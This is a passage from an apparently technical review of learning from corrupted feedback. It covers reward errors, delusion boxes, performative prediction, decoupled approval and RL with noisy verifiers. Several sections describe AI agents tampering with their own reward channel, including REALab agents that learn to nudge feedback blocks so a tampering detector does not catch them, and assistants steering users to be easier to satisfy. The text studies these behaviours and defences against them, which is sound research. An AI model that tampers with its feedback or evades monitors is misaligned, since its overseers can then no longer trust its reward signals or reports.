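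| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty made every policy worse than the one it started from. However, these figures are for each penalty at its best strength, which a developer who can't see the true reward would have trouble finding.

### When staying close does not help

A KL penalty can fail completely if very large errors are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases.

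Suppose that, because of errors in the reward, the reference policy's answers have an observed reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy gives such answers with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises the average observed reward by at least about 10. With $t = 1{,}000$, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15. With $t = 100{,}000$, it is 0.0024, and 99.99% of the answers are the same as before. The new policy can therefore get a large observed reward with almost no KL penalty, even though its answers are no better.

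The chi-squared divergence in the same example rises from about 100,000 to 10 million, so a penalty based on it would prevent this. But that penalty would also fail if the errors were heavy-tailed enough to have infinite variance.

Kwa and colleagues also study keeping only answers that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold is like using a quantiliser with a smaller $p$. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the selected answers end up no better than average as the threshold rises. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, either raising the threshold or weakening the KL penalty can increase true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit.

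Independence matters. Suppose a reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors on those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go to overrated middling answers, so stricter selection can't raise the average quality by more than one standard deviation. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example in a footnote, put the limit at zero, but it is one standard deviation.)

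The two reward models tested appeared to be light-tailed, so this failure may be uncommon at present. It can't happen in a CRMDP with rewards between 0 and 1. But a bounded error can still do harm if it affects an answer the reference policy already gives often. In one such case, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a method that kept changes to the policy within a fixed limit raised the observed reward to 0.87 but lowered the true reward from the reference policy's 0.31 to 0.04. A quantiliser has the same problem. If the reference policy gives a worthless answer 30% of the time and that answer has the top score, a quantiliser that keeps the top 30% will always give it.

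### Early stopping in supervised learning

The closest counterpart for labels is early stopping, or ending training before the model fully fits its data. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, trained a network on handwritten digits after replacing some of the labels at random. After 200 passes through the data, the network had learned almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, and did worse on new digits. When they stopped after a few passes, the network's answers matched the true labels of nearly all the training images, even with half the labels corrupted.

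They prove a similar result for a simple network and inputs that form tight clusters, each with one true label. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. After a limited number of steps, the network gives every input its true label, and its parameters are still close to their starting values. They would have to move much further to fit the wrong labels. Inputs in a cluster are nearly alike, so early training moves their predictions together towards the majority label. Fitting a wrong label takes longer because the network has to separate one input from its close neighbours.

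Early stopping resembles a penalty for leaving a reference policy, since both keep a model near its starting point. But early stopping works because wrong labels are a minority among similar examples, so if an annotator labels every small fluffy dog "cat", the network will learn that mistake early.

Stopping early can also help with false rewards if the policy improves before it finds them. Accuracy with best-of-N first rose and then fell, so a developer with some reliable answers could have used them to choose the best $N$. But a false reward may be easier to learn than a true one. In Mancuso and colleagues' Corners grid, an agent trained on the false rewards reached its best observed reward after about 5,400 episodes, because it only had to keep moving in one direction to reach a corrupt corner. An agent trained on the true rewards needed about 31,400 episodes to learn the way to the goal.

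## What changes when the learner can influence its own feedback?

An agent that can alter its own reward channel can produce a false reward wherever it is, instead of having to find one. In the basic CRMDP, the corruption function is fixed in advance. For example, the shower's sensor is faulty whether or not the robot ever stands there. Everitt and colleagues list as an open question what happens if the agent's actions can influence the corruption function, for example because the agent builds a "delusion box" around itself.

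### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced the delusion box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. It is a programmable filter between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program $d$ for the box. If the world sends the observation $o$, the agent receives $d(o)$. The box passes observations through unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

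Ring and Orseau argue, mostly without formal proofs, that three of four idealised agents would use the box:

- A reinforcement-learning agent sets its observed reward to the maximum.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by what it observes, feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, replaces the world with a predictable sequence.
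- A knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability $P$ and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without using it. Ring and Orseau make the comparison as unfavourable to the box as possible. If there is no box, trying to use it earns 0 and ignoring it earns 1. Using the box is then worth at least $P$, and ignoring it at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, so the agent uses the box at the latest when

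$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

A robot that earns 0.8 per step in the kitchen will use the box by the time it is 83% sure the box exists, and a robot that earns 0.1 per step will use it by the time it is 53% sure.

Once the observed reward is stuck at its maximum, the agent can lose reward only if something changes the agent itself. Ring and Orseau show for a simple case that the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

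A reply to this work, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should value states of the world as described by its own model, instead of its observations. Reprogramming the box changes only the observations, so such an agent gains nothing by it. The reply concedes that the model has to be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This doesn't resolve the problem of corrupted rewards, because the CR agent also uses observed reward only as evidence, and it still fails when its evidence isn't enough to identify the good states.

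### Putting the channel into the state

We can return to an ordinary CRMDP by making the channel's condition part of the state, as in the earlier wireheading example. Suppose the robot can flip a switch in the hall that jams its sensor at 1.

| Room | Sensor | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Working | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | Jammed | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hall | Working | 0.1 | 0.1 |
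| Hall | Jammed | 0.1 | 1 |

Flipping the switch is now just a move from one state to another. An agent that maximises observed reward flips the switch and then has no reason to leave the hall, where it loses 0.7 per step.

The No Free Lunch theorem still applies to the enlarged model, but the positive results become much harder to use. A house with $n$ rooms now has $2n$ states, up to half of them corrupt. The quantiliser's guarantee then allows a regret of 0.91 per step. Theorem 19, on decoupled feedback, requires each state to be observed from more than $2q$ states if none of those observing states is safe. With $q = n$, that is more states than the model has, so the designers would need a safe state, such as a laboratory where someone repairs the sensor before every reading.

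A full delusion box is worse because, with 11 reward levels, each room's channel could map true rewards to observed ones in $11^{11}$ (about 285 billion) ways. Only one of these mappings reports every reward correctly.

Exploration also becomes dangerous, because the quantiliser visits every state first and will eventually jam its own sensor. If the jam is permanent, the agent can't return to the states where the sensor works, and the environment no longer meets the condition that every state can be reached from every other. A delusion box can also falsify the agent's information about its current state, which the basic model takes to be correct.

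In many systems, the feedback comes from a person. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and could encourage the user to play addictive games, because a user who wants only games is easy to satisfy. The paper's corrupt feedback MDP extends the CRMDP to any kind of feedback, including answers to the agent's questions. For the assistant, the MDP's state must include the user's mental state and sources of information. Kumar and colleagues say it is difficult to choose one corruption function for all this. For example, a misinformed user may approve of a bad investment while their bank balance still shows the loss correctly.

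### Is supervised learning immune?

A program that learns from a fixed set of labelled photographs can't influence its feedback, because its answers change neither the photographs nor the labels. Christiano treats this independence as the defining feature of supervised learning. Many deployed systems lack it, because people act on their predictions and the results become the next training set.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this case. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the rate itself makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

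$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if it minimises this risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

One of their examples, with numbers added, can describe a bank that predicts whether loan applicants will default. Half the applicants belong to a riskier group. If the bank treated everyone alike, 60% of this group and 40% of the other would default. But the bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, so each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% raises the actual risk by 0.3 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

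| Model | Prediction for the riskier group | Actual defaults | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Performatively stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Performatively optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The model with the lowest loss is the least accurate about the probabilities. It exaggerates the difference between the groups because that makes the outcomes easier to predict, and more people in the riskier group default as a result. This is a milder version of what the prediction-seeking agent does with the delusion box.

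Ordinary retraining doesn't aim for the third row. It treats the latest data as given and fits them. Starting from a prediction of 60%, the bank observes 63% defaults and predicts 63%, then observes 63.9%, and so on towards 64.3%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

- The distribution is $\varepsilon$-sensitive, which means that a change of one unit in the parameters moves it by at most $\varepsilon$. They measure the move by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other.
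- The gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The loss curves upwards everywhere by at least $\gamma$, and $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$.

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In effect, a change in one model must cause a smaller change in the next, which is retrained on data the first one influenced. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 and is wrong every time, with a loss of 1. Always predicting 1/2 would give a loss of 1/4.

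*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this literature, describes methods that prevent such jumps by slowing retraining. Methods other than full retraining can also converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to stability.

However, a stable model can still perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model is close to every optimal one if the loss curves strongly enough and doesn't change too fast with the data. Without such conditions, stable and optimal models can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$.

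### Incentives that the training method hides

Whether a learner exploits its influence depends on the training method as well as on the loss. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In one, a program predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected squared error at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no randomness at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but lets the program predict the first number without error at the next step.

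Ordinary gradient descent learned the honest prediction, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error and ignores how an earlier guess affects later error. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cheat had lower errors by the time they were compared, so they were copied more often.

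Making an agent ignore future rewards isn't always enough either. In a second test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues gave a Q-learning agent a discount factor of zero, so that it would count only the current reward and defect. In three runs out of five, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees cooperation followed by cooperation, which earns 0, and defection followed by defection, which earns −1/2. It therefore learns that cooperating earns about as much as defecting, even though defecting would always earn more at the current step.

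Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed both what users liked and which users stayed. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and the users' interests drifted further. As a remedy, they rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence mostly benefited another learner. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the recommender.

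### Judging one action while taking another

An alternative is to change which action the feedback is about. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, let an agent act freely but never train it on the score of the action it has just taken. At each step:

1. The agent's policy $\pi$ draws an action $a$ to take and, independently, an action $k$ to ask about.
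2. The agent takes $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$ and may corrupt the channel.
3. A supervisor judges how good $k$ would have been in the original state $s$. This judgement, $\delta(s,k)$, is called approval and takes account of long-term consequences.
4. The agent receives the approval through the channel, which may have added an error $c_{s'}$.
5. The agent makes $k$ more likely in proportion to the score it received.

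Since the approval already covers the long term, the agent only has to maximise it one step at a time.

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper with the feedback channel, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the score the agent receives.

| Action taken | Action judged | True approval | Score received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
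| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary training uses only the rows in which the two actions match. In those rows tampering scores 10 and work scores 1, so the agent learns to tamper. When the two actions are drawn independently, all four rows occur. If the agent tampers half the time, work averages 6 and tampering averages 5. Tampering raises both averages equally, so work stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers.

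The general proof splits the expected policy gradient in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The error $c_{s'}$ depends on the action taken, $a$, and not on the action judged, $k$, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. The last factor is zero because $\sum_k \pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \sum_k \pi = \nabla 1 = 0$. The remaining term is the gradient the agent would follow if the channel were perfect. In ordinary training, $k$ and $a$ are the same action, so the error depends on the action judged and the expectation can't be factored this way.

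This works even if every reading is false, provided the error doesn't depend on the question, whereas the majority vote in Theorem 19 requires most readings to be true.

### Tests in REALab

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to test for tampering. The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks on the floor rather than through a separate reward channel. It can push or carry these blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones.

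Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1. A large apple behind a door was worth 10, and collecting it ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
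| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval one step at a time. An agent trained this way has no reason to walk over to the blocks, though it will grab them if it passes by. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The last 6% is probably accidental, since an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks disturbed them equally often.

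When Uesato and colleagues tried the detector on an agent that hadn't trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. But the agent that did train against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results may overstate how well decoupled approval works. The blocks mostly let the agent shift all its scores by the same amount, which is close to what the proof assumes. The approval came from a network already trained on the true rewards, not from a person. The agents could also collect apples without touching the blocks, whereas an assistant can't do its job without influencing its user.

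### What decoupled approval still needs

The assumption that tampering shifts every score equally is strong, and Uesato and colleagues say it will often fail. Some violations are fairly harmless. If tampering jams the score at 1, as the shower does, and the agent tampers with probability $p$, then the average score is 1 for work and $p$ for tampering. Work's average is still higher when $p < 1$, but the agent learns more slowly the more it tampers, and not at all if it always tampers.

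The dangerous violations are actions that raise only their own scores, such as persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good. Suppose tampering adds 10 to the score for tampering and nothing to the score for work. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, tampering scores $10p$ on average and work scores 1, so training discourages tampering when $p$ is below 10% and encourages it when $p$ is above 10%. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough.

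The supervisor also has a harder job, because judging an action that nobody took means imagining its consequences. The proof assumes that these judgements are accurate. The method removes only the reward for tampering, so an agent can still tamper by accident or because the supervisor mistakenly approves. The guarantees also don't cover how a neural network generalises to situations that didn't occur in training.

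### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A system that answers questions can influence the world only through people who read its answers. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke used this fact in 2017 to design the counterfactual oracle. In Uesato and colleagues' summary of the design, the human supervisor never sees an answer that is used as training feedback.

For example, the oracle might predict tomorrow's share price. Usually people read the answer, and the oracle receives no score. In occasional episodes, chosen at random, the answer stays sealed and an automatic system later scores it against the actual price. The oracle can't raise its score with a prediction that would come true only because investors read it, since nobody has read the scored answers. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) equates this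 scheme with a familiar kind of supervised learning. The inputs and labels in the scored episodes again don't depend on the prediction.

The draw has to come after the answer, so that the oracle can't behave differently when it will be scored. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* similarly proposes picking the cases to label at random after the system has decided, which keeps the training cases representative of the rest.

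The drawback of this protection is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the loan example, it would predict that 60% of the riskier group default, which is correct if the prediction stays sealed. If the bank acts on the prediction, 63% default. For forecasts that change people's behaviour more, the gap could make the answer useless. Training is also slow, because if one answer in a hundred is sealed, it takes 100,000 questions to obtain 1,000 scored examples.

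The scheme also still leaves a way for answers to affect scores. An answer that people read today can change the conditions under which tomorrow's sealed answer is scored, for instance by making the market calmer and easier to predict. A learner that treats each question separately gains nothing from this. But in Krueger and colleagues' tests, adding population-based training was enough to make learners sacrifice accuracy at one step for an easier task at the next. The same could happen to an oracle if its developers kept whichever version had the best record over many questions.

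## What happens when language models are trained with error-prone checkers?

A language model trained on mathematics problems usually can't alter the program that checks its answers, but that program can still make mistakes. Training with such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it became widespread in 2025. The model generates several answers to a prompt. The program, called a verifier, compares each answer with an answer key, or runs tests on it if the answer is code, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

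The prompts are fixed, as in supervised learning, but the model generates its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. False rewards are therefore most dangerous when the same kind of answer earns them on every prompt.

Verifiers make many mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects the answer 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from 58 studies. The table shows three of their examples, with Youden's index, $J$, calculated from the rates.

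| Verifier for mathematics answers | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The most common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and calculates each answer's advantage from its reward $r_i$:

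$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

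Rewards matter only relative to others in the same group. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number has no effect, because subtracting the average cancels the constant and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier.

### Youden's index as a threshold

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze how random verifier errors affect this method. As before, $a$ and $b$ are the false-positive and false-negative rates. Let $w$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly.

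1. On average, a right answer earns $J = 1-a-b$ more than a wrong one.
2. Subtracting the group average doesn't affect this difference. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ turns it into $J/\sigma$. In a large group, $\sigma^2 = q(1-q)$, where $q = a + J(1-w)$ is the average observed reward.
3. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the policy gradient lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, at a rate of $\eta\, w(1-w)\, J/\sigma$.
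4. A small change in the log-odds changes $w$ by $w(1-w)$ times as much. Therefore

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2.$$

As long as the model gives both right and wrong answers, every factor on the right-hand side except $J$ has a fixed sign. If $J$ is positive, the probability of a wrong answer falls toward zero. If $J$ is zero, it stays the same on average. If $J$ is negative, it rises toward one. Rad and colleagues conclude that when $J$ is positive, noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

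They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They flipped the test results at random with fixed probabilities and averaged five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
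| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results support the threshold at $J = 0$. They don't show that noisy training eventually catches up, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

The equation also suggests that catching up may take longer than the paper's rule of thumb implies. The rule is that $J = 0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps, which is right for a prompt the model solves half the time. But if both error rates are 25%, the equation makes learning three times as slow for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time, and nine times as slow for one it solves 1% of the time. When rewards are correct, a rare right answer gets a large advantage because it stands out from its group, but when they are noisy, false acceptances outnumber right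 answers and inflate the standard deviation, which shrinks that advantage.

The same formula can explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives at $J = 0.3$. For a prompt the model solves 12.8% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. For prompts the model usually gets right, false negatives slow learning more. Rad and colleagues instead explain the result at $J = 0.3$ with their formula for late training, but that formula predicts faster progress with false positives alone, the opposite of what they observed.

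### What a correction can and can't do

Cai and colleagues treat the verifier as a noisy channel with fixed error rates and propose two corrections. The backward correction uses the surrogate reward $(\hat r - a)/J$. The forward correction reweights the gradient and needs only the false-negative rate.

Training can work when only the error rate $b$ is known. Suppose each accepted answer has a weight of $b$ and each rejected answer a weight of $-(1-b)$. If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a right answer has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a wrong answer has an average weight of $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$. The model therefore learns to avoid wrong answers, at a speed proportional to $J$.

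These weights are the observed reward minus the constant $1-b$, and the surrogate reward is the observed reward shifted and divided by $J$. GRPO's normalization cancels the shifts and the scaling. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the surrogate rewards are 1.286 and −0.143, but the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. Only a negative $J$ would change the advantages, because dividing by it reverses the ranking.

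According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by correcting after the normalisation. Dividing the advantages by $J$ then makes each update larger but doesn't change the answers' relative advantages, so *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

A change of scale can still raise the final accuracy if training also includes a KL penalty, because noise weakens the reward's pull against the penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that the accuracy at which reward and penalty balance is strictly lower with noise. If $v_0$ is the reference policy's accuracy on a prompt and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the paper's formula for the final accuracy $v$ amounts to

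$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{v_0}{1-v_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards at that accuracy. Take $v_0 = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$.

| Training rewards | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 53.9% |
| Noisy, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$ | 46.5% |
| Noisy, with advantages divided by $J = 0.7$ | 53.8% |

More training wouldn't help in the second row, because the model has already converged. The correction recovers nearly all of the loss, but weakening the penalty by 30% would do the same. The correction can do more than a weaker penalty if error rates differ between prompts, because it then strengthens the signal most where the verifier is least reliable.

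In experiments by Cai and colleagues, both corrections beat uncorrected training. They report that models learned faster with the forward correction and that training stayed stable under heavier noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, they give a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues sent about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model to be rechecked.

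*Noise-corrected GRPO* instead estimates both error rates from a set of labelled answers. With existing reward models, its correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Under artificial noise, one small model did better with the correction than with correct rewards, so the correction probably does more than remove the effect of the noise.

### How much random noise costs

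In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that some kinds of noise barely lowered performance. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and measured the share of tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for some groups of answers. The model scored 89.0% with correct rewards. It scored within 1 point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, lost about 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences at 30% and below, since at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

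Plesner and colleagues found that errors did less harm when they affected whole groups of answers. At an error rate of 10%, the model's best score fell from 90.0% to 89.1% when they reversed the checker's verdicts on whole groups, and to 86.4% when they reversed verdicts individually. Reversing a group turns its advantages from $A$ into $-A$. If each group is reversed with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$, so the signal shrinks by the same factor on every prompt.

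Individual errors can also create a signal where there should be none. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong. If the verifier gets all eight verdicts wrong, it accepts every answer, and the advantages are still zero. If it falsely accepts only one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. With a 10% error rate, the verifier falsely accepts at least one answer in 57% of such groups. The false signals average out over many groups, but they make training more erratic.

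Gupta and Joshi report a similar tolerance in experiments by Ang Lv and colleagues. When Lv's team reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though $J$ was 0.4 in that case. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, individual errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. Those experiments used a KL penalty and left out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

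*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computing power can make up for a checker's errors. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They added false positives and false negatives, then increased the number of answers per prompt. The accuracy gap between models trained with and without these errors persisted even with much more computing, which suggests that noise does more than slow learning.

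This counts against the practical advice to overcome noise by using more compute, but it doesn't refute Rad and colleagues' equation. Sampling more answers per prompt estimates the average update more precisely, but the average itself stays proportional to $J/\sigma$. The equation predicts that a model will catch up after more training steps, and only without a KL penalty.

### Wrong answer keys

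The answer key can also be wrong, even when the verifier applies its rules correctly. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on wrong answers improved it greatly, to within 5 points of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined that dataset in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that eight of a sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker hadn't recognised an equivalent form. After checking the full set with language models and by hand, they removed 16.4% of it and kept 12,769 problems with wrong answer keys.

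Training on these keys lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points compared with training on correct keys, and did no better than rewarding any answer in the right format. Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples and trained five models on each version.

The table compares these losses with those from random errors.

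| Source | Model and task | Errors in training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 20% of groups reversed | Less than 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 30% of groups reversed | 2.0 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 2.2 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions reversed | 3.8 |
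| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 10% of keys wrong | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | All keys wrong | 8.5–10.0 |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models, database queries | 62% of keys wrong | 5.7–12.1 |

The results of these papers are more consistent than their titles suggest. With 50% wrong keys, Zhu and Kang's models scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than those trained on correct keys. The loss from reversing 40% of questions falls within that range. The largest losses in the table come from datasets in which most or all of the keys are wrong, and none of the random-noise experiments used that many wrong keys.

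Youden's index also helps to explain what a wrong key does. The verifier rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate for that prompt is 1. If a share $m$ of the model's wrong answers match the key, the false-positive rate is $m$, and

$$J = 1 - m - 1 = -m.$$

A wrong answer key therefore reverses learning on its prompt, but only as strongly as the model already tends to give that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the more general point that a label affects this kind of reinforcement learning only if the model can produce a matching answer, whereas every wrong label affects training in supervised classification. Cross-entropy training does nearly the opposite, pushing the model hardest towards labels to which it assigns low probability.

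Zhu and Kang's keys were harmful because they came from the model's own mistakes, which it could easily repeat. During training, the model collected 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones. Its answers became shorter, and given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

The formula doesn't explain why training with random keys left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before. Random numbers between 1 and 1,000 should almost never match the model's answers, so $J$ should be close to zero and training should have little effect. One possibility is that the few rewards the model received were for accidental matches, which taught it something arbitrary.

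Correcting for the average error rate can't fix wrong answer keys. If half the keys are wrong, $J$ is 1 on half the prompts and negative on the rest. The correction multiplies every advantage by the same positive number, so advantages still have the wrong sign on the prompts where $J$ is negative. Even with the true noise rates, Cai and colleagues' forward correction brought no consistent improvement in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

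### Using the majority's answer as the key

Some developers train without an answer key and reward the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose the right answer is 7, and eight attempts give 12, 12, 3, 5, 9, 20, 31 and 40. The most common answer, 12, is wrong, so the two attempts that gave it are rewarded by mistake. The other six are also wrong and receive zero reward, so six of the eight rewards are correct.

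This is why majority voting can work well at first. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training, even though only 37% of the majority answers were. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

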